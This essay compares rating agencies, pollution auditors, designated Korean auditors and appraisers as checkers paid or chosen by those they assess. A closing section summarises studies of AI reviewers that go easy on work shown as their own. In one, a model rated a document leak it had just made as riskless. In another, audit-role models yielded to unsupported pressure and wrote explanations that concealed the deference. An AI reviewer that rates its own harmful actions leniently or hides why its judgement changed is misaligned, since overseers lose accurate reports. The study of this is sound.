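An investor-pays rule would not address the conflict of interest that arises when the investor and the arranger of a loan share an owner, as they sometimes do. Asset managers such as Apollo and KKR have insurance affiliates, and managers like these also create private loans for insurers to buy. Regulators can struggle to detect such ties. In 2026 insurers controlled by Mark Walter, the chief executive of Guggenheim Partners, disclosed that they had failed to label more than $20 billion of loans as affiliated, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance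 Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026).

### What the insurance regulators have done

The NAIC began by requiring insurers to prove that any private rating issued from 2018 onwards exists, and to renew it every year. Since 2022 they have also had to file the agency's written reasons for the rating. From 2024, an insurer that couldn't produce them had to treat the bond as if it were rated CCC, with a capital charge of 23.8%. Drexler and Polacek think these requirements may be why the insurers that lost most from the reform no longer stand out in their use of private ratings.

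In August 2024 the NAIC gave its analysts the power to challenge a rating they consider an unreasonable measure of risk. They can compare the bond's yield with those of similar bonds, which should work well if investors notice inflated ratings and demand higher yields. The power was due to start in January 2026. The Chicago paper treats it as having started then, but KBRA (2026) reported in June that the start had been delayed. That same month, hackers broke into the system the NAIC uses to classify insurers' investments, and the NAIC had to extend its deadlines for private ratings (Recamara, 2026, *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach*).

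The NAIC is designing a review of the rating agencies. In September it told the Senate Banking Committee that it might test an agency's ratings more often, give them less weight or restrict their use, according to Beinsure's *NAIC tightens oversight of private credit and insurer investments* (2026). That would penalize an agency for inflating ratings even if all its clients were happy with it. *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in October that insurers are resisting a separate proposal to change capital rules for asset-backed securities.

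Insurers can also choose their regulator, to some extent, by choosing their home state. Apollo's chief executive, Marc Rowan, warned in September that states may be tempted to attract insurers with looser rules. Apollo has a large stake in the outcome, but the risk is real, and the same risk arises when issuers can choose between rating agencies.

### A third agency in the corporate bond market

From the mid-1990s, Fitch grew from a minor rating agency into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, and it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* Where Fitch gained more of the market, the two older agencies gave higher grades, and their grades matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less well. This is evidence against adding more agencies, which many people wanted after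 the 2008 crisis because they blamed a lack of competition.

The drop in accuracy matters more than the higher grades, because grades could have risen if companies in those industries had become safer. However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for some other reason. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) re-examined the question and attributed the link to differences between industries rather than to competition.

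Xia's study of Egan-Jones found that S&P's ratings improved when that rival arrived, the opposite of what Becker and Milbourn found with Fitch. The likely reason is that a company unhappy with S&P could hire Fitch but not Egan-Jones, whose ratings instead gave investors something to compare with S&P's. If both results hold, we can learn little from the number of agencies without knowing who chooses between them. In the private letter market, borrowers and insurers can choose the newer agencies, and regulators have few public ratings to compare with theirs.

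### The threat of lawsuits

Congress tightened the law in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. The act made rating agencies easier to sue by letting investors argue that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate. It required the SEC to examine every agency each year and to study whether someone other than the issuer should assign agencies to deals. It also required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, but it didn't change state insurance rules. Later SEC rules barred sales staff from taking part in ratings and made agencies publish more about their methods and past performance. Partnoy (2017) argues in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* that the reforms failed, partly because regulators didn't carry them out as Congress intended.

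The agencies avoided one of the act's main liability rules within days. The act removed an exemption that had protected them from liability when an issuer quoted their ratings in its offering documents, so they refused to let issuers quote them. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for many asset-backed securities, and that market stopped until the SEC waived the requirement.

Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang conclude in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015) that rating agencies became more anxious to protect themselves after the act, but no more accurate. The agencies gave companies lower corporate bond ratings than they had given comparable companies before the act, and they issued more false warnings. Bond and share prices also reacted less when the agencies downgraded a company.

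Their count of false warnings is weaker evidence against the ratings than it seems, because it treats a speculative grade as false if the bond doesn't default within a year. By S&P's figures, about 12% of companies rated B default over three years, or roughly 4% a year, so about 96% of correct B ratings would count as false warnings. Any agency that became stricter would therefore give more false warnings. The weaker price reactions are better evidence, because they suggest that investors learned less from each downgrade.

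An agency has good reason to respond to lawsuits by lowering its ratings. Investors who lose money on an AA bond may sue, but hardly anyone sues over a sound bond rated too low. If the agency lowers only the grades it is unsure about, a BB may mean a weak company or merely a complicated one, and users can't tell which. Dodd-Frank seems to have made ratings less lenient without making them more accurate, the reverse of what Bonsall thinks happened in the 1970s.

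### Loans that cost more after a downgrade

Dodd-Frank did not remove the agencies' dependence on their clients either. Herpfer and Maturana's *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* measures what a downgrade costs the client by using performance-sensitive loans, in which the interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. For example, a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney arranged in 2005 charged the same interest at A+ and at A, but a further cut to A- would have cost Disney up to $225,000 a year. An agency with no interest in Disney's costs should be no more reluctant to cut the rating from A to A- than from A+ to A.

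The agencies were less likely to downgrade when a downgrade was expensive. A one-standard-deviation increase in the cost reduced the quarterly chance of a downgrade by 0.67 percentage points, from an average of about 2.6%. The agencies were also slower to make the costly downgrades they did make. The effect was stronger when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate, especially for clients that promised more business.

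The pattern also appeared within a single loan over time, after the company had agreed to the terms, and companies facing a high cost did not perform better afterwards. This is evidence against the possibility that companies expecting to do well chose these loans, which would have made fewer downgrades correct. Hidden information doesn't explain the pattern either, since the agencies showed the same reluctance after a fall in commodity prices that anybody could see.

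The banks that made the loans knew about the problem. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, they charged more interest, by about 6% of the average margin. They also sold these loans more often and sooner. The mutual funds and other investors who bought them got less of that extra interest, so the least informed users bore more of the risk.

Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies changed after S&P and Moody's paid a combined total of more than $2 billion to settle the government's cases over mortgage ratings. The agencies' reluctance to downgrade stayed about the same from 2001 to 2016, through the financial crisis and Dodd-Frank. The settlements punished inflated ratings on securities that had failed spectacularly. A downgrade that comes two quarters late is harder to punish, because it looks like caution and there may be no email to prove otherwise.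 The SEC's examiners can't do much about it, because the law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings. They can check whether an agency followed its own procedures, but unlike the inspectors who read auditors' files, they can't tell the agency that it reached its conclusion without enough evidence.

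## What happens when the assessed party neither picks nor pays the checker?

After the American reforms, companies and issuers still chose and paid their own checkers. The best evidence on what happens when the assessed party does neither comes from factories in western India, where researchers could measure for themselves what the checkers were supposed to measure.

### Buying a clean report in Gujarat

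In 1995 farmers in the state of Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. In response, the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the state's pollution board.

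The rules looked strict. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and no team could audit more than 15 plants a year. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years. The pollution board could take away an auditor's certificate for false reporting and void that auditor's other reports.

According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), everyone involved thought the audits were worthless. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and the plants that disclosed their price had paid 24,000 rupees on average. Taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

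The three-year limit didn't help because an auditor who had to leave one plant needed to find another, and a reputation for leniency made that easier. The threat to take away certificates was weak because nobody repeated the measurements to find out whether a reading was false.

### Four changes at once

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the pollution board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that seemed to need an audit from a private firm. They chose about half at random and changed four things:

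1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning. These repeats are called backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

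The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could check both groups of auditors against an independent measurement.

| | Plant chose the auditor | Assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of chimney dust just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
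| Readings of all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' and independent readings, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | about 0.09 too low |

Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, while the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. An auditor inventing a reading had reason to put it just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), because the plant would then pass without looking suspiciously clean.

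The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assigned auditors' readings became more accurate but were still slightly too low on average, so the auditors had not overcorrected by failing more plants to be safe, much as rating agencies seem to have done by lowering their grades after Dodd-Frank.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant it had been assigned than at one that had hired it. The new system therefore didn't work merely by attracting more honest auditors. A stricter comparison that also adjusts for each plant's true pollution gives a result in the same direction, but it is less certain because it uses far fewer readings.

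About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants with assigned auditors polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. These plants had the most reason to cut pollution because they faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The pollution board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over a limit, but in more than 70% where a plant was over ten times the limit.

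The size of the fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, though the direction is still clear. The same project also increased ordinary enforcement at other randomly chosen plants, where retired officials roughly doubled the number of government inspections, from two a year to four. By contrast, the preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) showed no significant fall in pollution at these plants, although they received more citations.

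### Which part did the work?

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered, because every plant in the reformed group got every part. The researchers had too few plants to test each part alone, and they also doubted that the parts would work alone. If the plant still chooses the auditor, the auditor fears losing the next contract as well as failing a backcheck. If the plant can't choose but the fee doesn't cover sampling, the auditor will make the numbers up. And an auditor with a generous fee and no backchecks can pocket the money, or hand some of it back to the plant.

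The second year's data hint that paying auditors for accuracy affected what they reported. The pollution that assigned auditors reported fell gradually during 2009, presumably because their plants were getting cleaner. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began at the start of 2010. Nothing similar happened at the other plants.

That suggests the bonuses mattered, but the researchers had also just shown each auditor how accurate its first-year readings were and allocated auditors to plants again. Feedback or a new auditor could account for some of the jump. The bonuses can't explain everything either, because assigned auditors were already reporting more pollution in the first season of 2009, a year before anyone earned a bonus.

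The evidence that backchecks had an effect of their own is weaker. Near the end of the experiment, auditors whose work had recently been backchecked became more accurate at plants that had hired them. They had not expected checks at those plants, but presumably realized that checks could happen there too.

Pollution changes from day to day, and half of the backchecks took place more than ten days after the audit, so one mismatch doesn't prove that anybody lied. But comparing many readings can expose an auditor who habitually shades them, because honest differences tend to cancel out. If honest repeats typically differ by one standard deviation, the average difference across 25 of them will typically be only 0.2 standard deviations, so an auditor who reports 0.6 standard deviations too low every time will stand out.

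The researchers tentatively estimate an extra cost of about $1,300 per plant and a benefit from cleaner air and water of about $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to see the system deteriorate, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

A pollution reading is also simpler than most things an auditor or a rating agency judges. Someone who reports a number without taking a sample knows it is made up, so the Gujarat results are good evidence about deliberate catering to clients. They are much weaker evidence about an honest professional who reads an ambiguous contract in the client's favour.

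### What Gujarat kept and what it left out

The pollution board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and backchecks in 2012. They needed the High Court's permission to change a scheme that the court had created, and the new system didn't start until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the regulator nor the auditor can choose who audits which plant, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The plant pays a fixed fee. The state was still assigning auditors by lottery in 2020, as Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment Of Environment* (2020) shows.

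As of 2019, the board had not started the backchecks. Officials read the audit reports in the office, but nobody went back to the plants to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. No official gave a reason, but 3ie suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

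A staff shortage is plausible, because the state abolished 223 of the pollution board's 728 posts in February 2018, according to *Other important issues* (2022) by CAG, India's national audit office. The office also reviewed 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019, mostly on large plants such as power stations and refineries. It found that some of the auditors' air readings didn't match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. Only six reports calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those got the total wrong because the auditors hadn't converted the units. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors.

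These plants are not the small and medium ones in the experiment, and we can't tell from a mismatch whether the auditor was lenient or careless. Getting the units wrong looks like carelessness, which random assignment doesn't prevent, but a backcheck or an attentive reader would have caught the error. Gujarat's current system therefore differs from the one that cut false reports by 80%, and nobody has measured how much of that reduction remains.

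India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) nonetheless adopted the idea in national rules issued in August 2025, under which environmental auditors "shall" get their assignments at random. The rules leave the size of the fee to later guidelines. An auditor's listed duties also include audits that a company itself assigns, so it isn't clear how many audits will be assigned at random.

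### Auditors chosen by the Korean regulator

Ryu's *The Effect Of Auditor Designation On Audit Opinion* explains that since 1991 South Korea's regulator has designated auditors for companies it thinks likely to manipulate their accounts. The companies still pay the auditors that the regulator picks.

Investors seem to have valued these audits. *Assigned Auditors and Market Valuation* found that, in more than 4,000 annual observations from 1994 to 2002, share prices responded more favourably to profits that a designated auditor had checked, but reactions to losses did not differ significantly. This fits a concern among investors about inflated profits, since managers have little reason to invent losses to please them. In *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions*, Korean auditors judged a hypothetical write-down. The results suggest that designation makes auditors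 less willing to accept aggressive accounting and more likely to agree with one another.

Evidence from the accounts themselves is less supportive. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (2021) compared the same companies in years with and without a designated auditor and found no improvement in discretionary accruals, audit hours or the number of critical opinions. Companies were also just as likely to hit their profit targets. Other researchers had earlier found smaller accruals at companies with designated auditors. All of this evidence is limited because regulators designate an auditor when a company looks suspicious, and a company in trouble may have worse accounts that year whoever audits them.

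A newer scheme largely avoids that problem. Korea rewrote its audit law after a huge accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding came to light in 2015. Under the 2018 law, a company that has chosen its own auditor for six years in a row must accept the regulator's choice for the next three, whether or not it is under suspicion.

Two papers on this periodic scheme appeared in the same issue of a Korean accounting journal in September 2025 and reached opposite conclusions. *Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025) found that audit quality fell on average after designation and rose only at companies that had kept the same auditor for six years or more. *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation* (2025) found that quality rose, especially where auditors put in a lot of effort, and fell again when the designated period ended. Kim and Kim's *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation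 Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* also reported that accounts improved, judged mainly by whether companies smooth their profits from year to year.

The results are easier to reconcile if the benefit comes from ending a long relationship, whoever chooses the successor. That would explain why companies gained only when the previous auditor had been there for years. It would also explain why *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation* found that designated audits were no better overall than those of companies that had chosen their own auditor and had kept it for equally long.

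Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports a Korean Accounting Association analysis of companies due to have an auditor designated by the regulator. In the year before the designated auditor arrived, these companies' discretionary accruals fell from 0.016 to zero, and their existing auditors demanded more corrections. The outgoing auditors had no renewal to protect, as in the final term under Italy's rotation rule. Companies cited this as proof that replacing the auditor is enough. They have a point that replacement improves audits, but many of them would not have replaced their auditor without the law.

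Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports that companies also argued that smaller accruals might only mean that designated auditors refuse any unusual accounting treatment, even a correct one. Accruals alone can't show whether that is true. In Gujarat, measuring the pollution again made it possible to tell whether auditors were accurate or just strict, but nobody has done an equivalent check of Korean accounts.

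The cost is clearer. The average audit fee for a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*. The new law also introduced standard audit hours, so designation doesn't account for the whole increase. But Korea largely left the fee to negotiation, so a designated auditor can ask for more, knowing that the company can't go elsewhere. The Gujarat researchers had set a flat fee partly to prevent this. Researchers in Korea proposed outside monitoring of designated auditors' fees and a committee to mediate disputes, according to Asia Business Daily.

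Edaily's *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* (2026) reports that Korean regulators will reconsider the periodic scheme from scratch in 2027. They are also examining audits that audit firms took on at very low fees, amid fears that auditors will undercut one another once companies are free to choose again. A company that has just spent three years paying a high fee to an auditor it didn't want is likely to look for a cheap one.

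Korea gained less than Gujarat, as one would expect. Korean auditors were already doing real audits, so there was less to fix. The Korean auditor also serves for only three years out of nine, and its pay isn't tied to repeat checks of its work.

### House prices that loan officers needed

Before an American bank lends against a house, an appraiser estimates what the house is worth. Until 2009, the appraiser was often chosen by a loan officer or broker who earned a commission only if the loan went through. A valuation below the agreed price could stop the loan, and an appraiser who produced too many low valuations could expect less work.

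In 2007 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, sued an appraisal company for letting staff at Washington Mutual, a large lender, push for appraisers who would give the values they needed. He then negotiated the Home Valuation Code of Conduct with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy a large share of American mortgages. From May 2009 the two companies would buy a loan only if nobody who stood to earn a commission from it had picked the appraiser. Lenders had to leave the choice to staff outside sales or to an intermediary called an appraisal management company.

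This is a much smaller change than Gujarat's, since the lender still hired the appraiser and only moved the decision to different staff. The smaller change is useful because it comes closer to testing the effect of choice alone.

Lei Ding and Leonard Nakamura studied the code in *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct on Appraisal and Mortgage Outcomes* (2016), using data that included rejected loan applications. Inflated valuations became less common and valuations below the agreed price became more common, although the average valuation was still too high. Buyers also found it harder to get a mortgage, especially at first. House prices were falling at the time, so a low valuation was more likely to be right, but homes were also harder to value accurately because even the previous month's sale prices were out of date.

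Appraisers complained that the management companies kept a large part of the fee and gave the work to whoever was cheapest, including people who didn't know the neighbourhood. Congress replaced the code with similar rules in 2010 and required lenders to pay appraisers "customary and reasonable" fees. In *Are Appraisal Management Companies Value-Adding?* (2017), Jessica Shui and Shriya Murthy, at the agency that regulates Fannie Mae, compared appraisals arranged by management companies with other appraisals and found no clear overall difference in quality, despite the appraisers' complaints.

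The code did not address the bias that arises because appraisers usually know the price the buyer has agreed to pay. *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (2016), by Michael Eriksen and three economists at Fannie Mae, compares valuations of the same houses by two appraisers within six months of each other, when only one knew the agreed price. Those who knew it tended to value the house at that price or just above it. An appraiser can do this without fearing the loan officer, so changing who orders the appraisal can't fix it, though hiding the price might.

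### The rating board that Congress nearly created

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to take the choice of rating agency away from the banks that arrange structured deals. Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, had proposed that a board under the SEC, with investors in the majority, assign the agency that gives each new structured security its first rating. The board could use a lottery or favor agencies with good records, but it couldn't consider the issuer's preference. The issuer would still pay, and it could buy more ratings from anyone it liked.

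The extra ratings are less of a loophole than they seem. A bank could still have shopped for an AAA, but investors would have seen it next to an assigned agency's BBB.

The case for limiting the board to structured finance was strong, because a few large clients had more influence there than in corporate bonds. By Coffee's figures, six banks underwrote just over half of American mortgage securities in 2007. A board might also have helped new agencies, which can't win the clients they need to build a track record until they already have one.

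Opponents argued that an agency with guaranteed work has little reason to do it well, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as the government's own. The second objection pointed to a conflict in Dodd-Frank, because Congress was using the same law to remove ratings from federal rules so that people would rely on them less. Coffee traces the conflict to two different diagnoses. People who think agencies sell information want to end their dependence on issuers, while those who think they sell a regulatory license want to abolish the license, and Dodd-Frank tried to do both.

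The negotiators who merged the House and Senate bills replaced the board with a study. The SEC had two years to examine the idea and was then supposed to set up such a system unless it found a better one. Its staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013, but no assignment rule followed. The SEC could point to an existing rule that makes a deal's arranger share its data with agencies it hasn't hired, so that they can publish their own ratings. Few agencies published such ratings, because nobody was paying them to.

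So there is no direct evidence on whether the board would have worked. The CDO record suggests it would have solved only part of the problem, because an assigned agency would probably have used similar models and the same false loan data.

### Strangers, flat fees and lotteries

The usual objection to assigning auditors by lottery is that it ignores expertise. An auditor who knows banks may be assigned a shipyard. In Gujarat this hardly mattered, because any certified team could take the samples with standard equipment. Where the checker must first learn a client's books, Duflo and colleagues suggest making the assignment last longer than a year. Korea does that, and the fall in quality that one of the 2025 papers found may be due to the new auditor's unfamiliarity with the client. A lottery among suitably qualified firms would avoid the worst mismatches, though in a market with four large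 auditors there would be few firms to choose from.

Assigning the checker can also remove the reward for doing good work. This matters less when the assessed party sets the rewards, because a plant that wants a false reading won't pay extra for skill. But even under Gujarat's old system, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge somewhat more. A reform that removes this premium should replace it, and the jump in reported pollution in 2010 suggests that paying auditors for accuracy can work as a replacement.

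Pay for accuracy is much harder to arrange for bond ratings. An engineering college can measure a chimney again within a couple of weeks, but defaults are rare and take years. Suppose an accurate agency rates 300 bonds BBB, and 1% of such bonds should default within three years. It would have three defaults on average. An agency whose BBB bonds are twice as risky would average six, but the accurate agency would also have six or more about 8% of the time by luck. A board that based assignments on a few years of defaults would often reward the wrong agency. It could instead have a second team rate a sample of deals from the raw loan files, which is closer to a backcheck, although this would miss errors that come from a bad model both teams use.

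Somebody could also capture the assigner. A board that may weigh past performance has to decide what counts as good performance, and agencies would lobby over that. Having software draw names at random avoids that decision. A regulator can get some of the benefits of both methods by using backchecks to exclude the worst checkers and drawing at random from the rest.

A lottery only determines who audits whom, however. Somebody still decides who is eligible, what the fee is and whether anyone repeats the work. In Gujarat the lottery survived, but the backchecks never started. 3ie says existing auditors may have had something to do with this. If they did, they didn't need to influence who audited which plant, because without backchecks nobody would check their readings.

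## What can bias an AI reviewer that earns no fee?

Suppose a company asks an AI system to move its customer records to a new database. The system first writes a plan and adds plan annotations, which list the plan's assumptions, expected effects, risks and resource needs. It might state that the old database can be offline for two hours, that the move will lose no records, and that the work requires an administrator's password. An AI reviewer, a model that judges the plan before anyone accepts it, then recommends approval or rejection. The manager who decides may read little besides that recommendation.

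An AI reviewer does the job of a rating agency or an auditor. But it earns no fee, has no career and loses nothing if the preparer takes its next plan elsewhere, so it has no obvious motive to be lenient.

AI reviewers that earn no fee are still often lenient. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI system has finished a task on a computer. About two-thirds of their errors were accepting an incomplete task as a success, and this was every model's most common error. Favouritism towards a particular author can't easily explain an error they all shared, so a high approval rate is poor evidence of bias. To find bias, researchers have to change one thing about a review, such as who seems to have written the work, and keep everything else the same.

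### Reviewing its own work

A programmer can ask an AI coding assistant to write some code and then ask, in the same conversation, whether the code is safe to use. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this setting affects the answer. A conversation with a model consists of turns, some from the user and some from the model. The researchers kept the code the same and changed where it appeared:

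- **New conversation:** the user presented the code and asked for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model wrote the code and rated it in a single reply.
- **Previous turn:** the code appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on coding problems and on office tasks such as handling email.

For one set of coding problems, the researchers ran the software's own tests to find out which code worked. They then measured how well the ratings separated working code from broken code using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen piece of working code gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen piece of broken code. Perfect ratings score 1 and random ratings score 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 when the code appeared in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when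 the model wrote and rated the code in the same turn.

This drop in AUROC can let through many times more broken code. Suppose the ratings of working and broken code follow bell curves of equal width, and the user accepts everything rated above a cutoff that lets through 90% of the working code. About 2% of the broken code then gets through at an AUROC of 0.99, 24% at 0.92, and 33% at 0.89.

Ratings rose more for broken code than for working code, so a user can't correct for the bias by subtracting a point from every rating. An investor has the same problem with the grades of an agency that favours a few clients.

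In another test, the models wrote insecure code after following harmful instructions hidden in a project's files. In one version, they were five times more likely to approve the code when it appeared as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

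The effect was strongest when the model had written the code itself. When the researchers put another model's code in the same positions, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of examples could therefore judge it reliable and then see it fail on code it wrote. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently help, but moving the code to a new conversation did. The tasks were short and simple, however, and Khullar and colleagues did not study long jobs in which the author and the reviewer share hours of history.

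Unlike Andersen's auditors with the Raptors, the coding assistants had no client to lose, but they still went easier on their own work.

### Can a model favour its own work without being told?

Starting a new conversation would not help much if a model could still recognize its own work and preferred it. Several earlier studies seemed to show that models choosing between two answers to a question tended to pick their own. A model's own answer is sometimes the better one, so researchers looked at cases in which the judging model had answered wrongly. Many models still picked their own answer.

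Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that the judge also got these questions wrong itself. A judge that can't solve a problem may fail to recognize the right answer, no matter who wrote the wrong one. To separate this explanation from self-preference, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

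On a test of general knowledge, for example, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

Some of the remaining self-preference looks real. On the same test, the much larger Qwen2.5 72B favoured its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers by 19.3 points, although this figure comes from only 50 questions. Most of the judges were older models, so the share could be different today.

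A reviewer may approve a bad plan because it can't solve the problem itself, whether or not it wrote the plan. This uncertainty is more innocent than favouritism, but it harms the user just as much. If the planner and the reviewer are copies of the same model, the reviewer is likely to be uncertain where the planner went wrong. Rating agencies that relied on the same false loan data had a similar problem.

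*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed another possible clue, the author's writing style, by having each of ten models repeatedly choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But some models made better selections than others, and some judges were stricter. After the researchers adjusted for both and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, the remaining preference was 0.003 points, which is practically nothing.

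The researchers then labelled selections for the judge as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, while the true author made no detectable difference. Most of the judges both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

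This result is close to what Khullar and colleagues measured, although they reported that telling a model it had written the code had little effect. In their test, average ratings under different labels usually stayed within 0.5 points of each other on a ten-point scale, or 5% of the range. The 0.43 points that Chae and colleagues found are about 7% of the range from 1 to 7. Khullar and colleagues called their effect weak because the code's position in the conversation mattered much more, while Chae and colleagues had no larger effect to compare theirs with.

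The choice of task probably explains some of the remaining difference. Nobody can prove that one set of story ingredients is better than another, so a label can influence the score more easily. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by only about 0.2 points on a 1-to-10 scale and slightly lowered feasibility scores.

The experiments suggest that most models have little preference for their own work when nothing marks it as theirs. Labeling the work as the model's own creates a small bias, and having the model review it in the conversation where it did the work creates a much larger one. The students in the motorcycle experiment were also less biased when they read the file before learning their side.

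### The client, the boss and the colleague

An auditor also has to withstand pressure from people who want a different answer. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) gave models the role of a senior associate on an audit team. Its twelve settings each paired a model with a level of reasoning, and the models included recent ones such as OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

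In one case, a manufacturer had set aside $850,000 for customers who would not pay, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million. The model read management's explanation and gave its own estimate. Then the partner in charge, a fellow associate, a reviewer from another audit firm or the client's finance chief called the estimate too high or too low and asked the model to reconsider, without offering new information. Wang ran 9,050 follow-ups, including neutral requests to confirm the estimate.

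Under auditing standards, an estimate should change when new evidence arrives and not otherwise. As the standards require, the models' estimates moved significantly towards management's figure in eleven of the twelve settings when management's explanation came with supporting documents.

They also mostly kept their estimates when the client objected. The finance chief would want a lower estimate, because setting aside less money makes profits look higher. When he called the estimate too high, none of the settings using GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 ever lowered it. Claude Haiku 5.5 lowered it in about a third of the trials, and the Qwen model in about a quarter.

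Other challengers, who also offered no evidence, were more successful. The partner changed some estimates in all twelve settings, and the fellow associate and the outside reviewer each did so in eleven. The average shift was statistically significant in nine settings for the partner and in seven for each of the other two. The outside reviewer had no authority over the model and didn't work for its firm, so rank and membership can't fully explain the deference. The models seem to have treated people with a stake in the result differently from people without one.

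Wang also tested career incentives. In some messages the partner mentioned an upcoming promotion, and in others the finance chief mentioned a job opening at the client. The models changed their estimates less after these hints than after an irrelevant remark of similar length. They were also 41 percentage points more likely to refer the matter to a superior, and they often called the hint, especially the job opening, a threat to their independence. But both hints included praise, and an earlier message that only approved of the model's work also made models yield less. Praise may therefore partly explain why the estimates changed less, but the irrelevant remark did not produce warnings about independence.

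These results suggest that a model would be a good defence against pressure from a client such as Enron, but only if the client applies it directly. Enron got rid of Carl Bass by complaining to his firm. Similarly, a client that can't influence an AI reviewer may be able to influence the partner, who can then influence the reviewer.

When the models gave way, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 almost always moved towards the higher, more cautious estimate, while Sonnet, Haiku and the Gemma model moved in either direction. The cases had no correct figure, so the experiment shows how far the estimates moved but not whether they got worse. It also tested only one unsupported challenge at a time, and a finance chief with a good argument might sway the models more.

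The written record can hide the deference. After changing an estimate, the models usually explained the new figure by working it out again from the case, and only a minority of the explanations mentioned the challenger. A user who later reads such a file will think the partner and the reviewer reached the same figure independently.

### When a bad verdict has consequences

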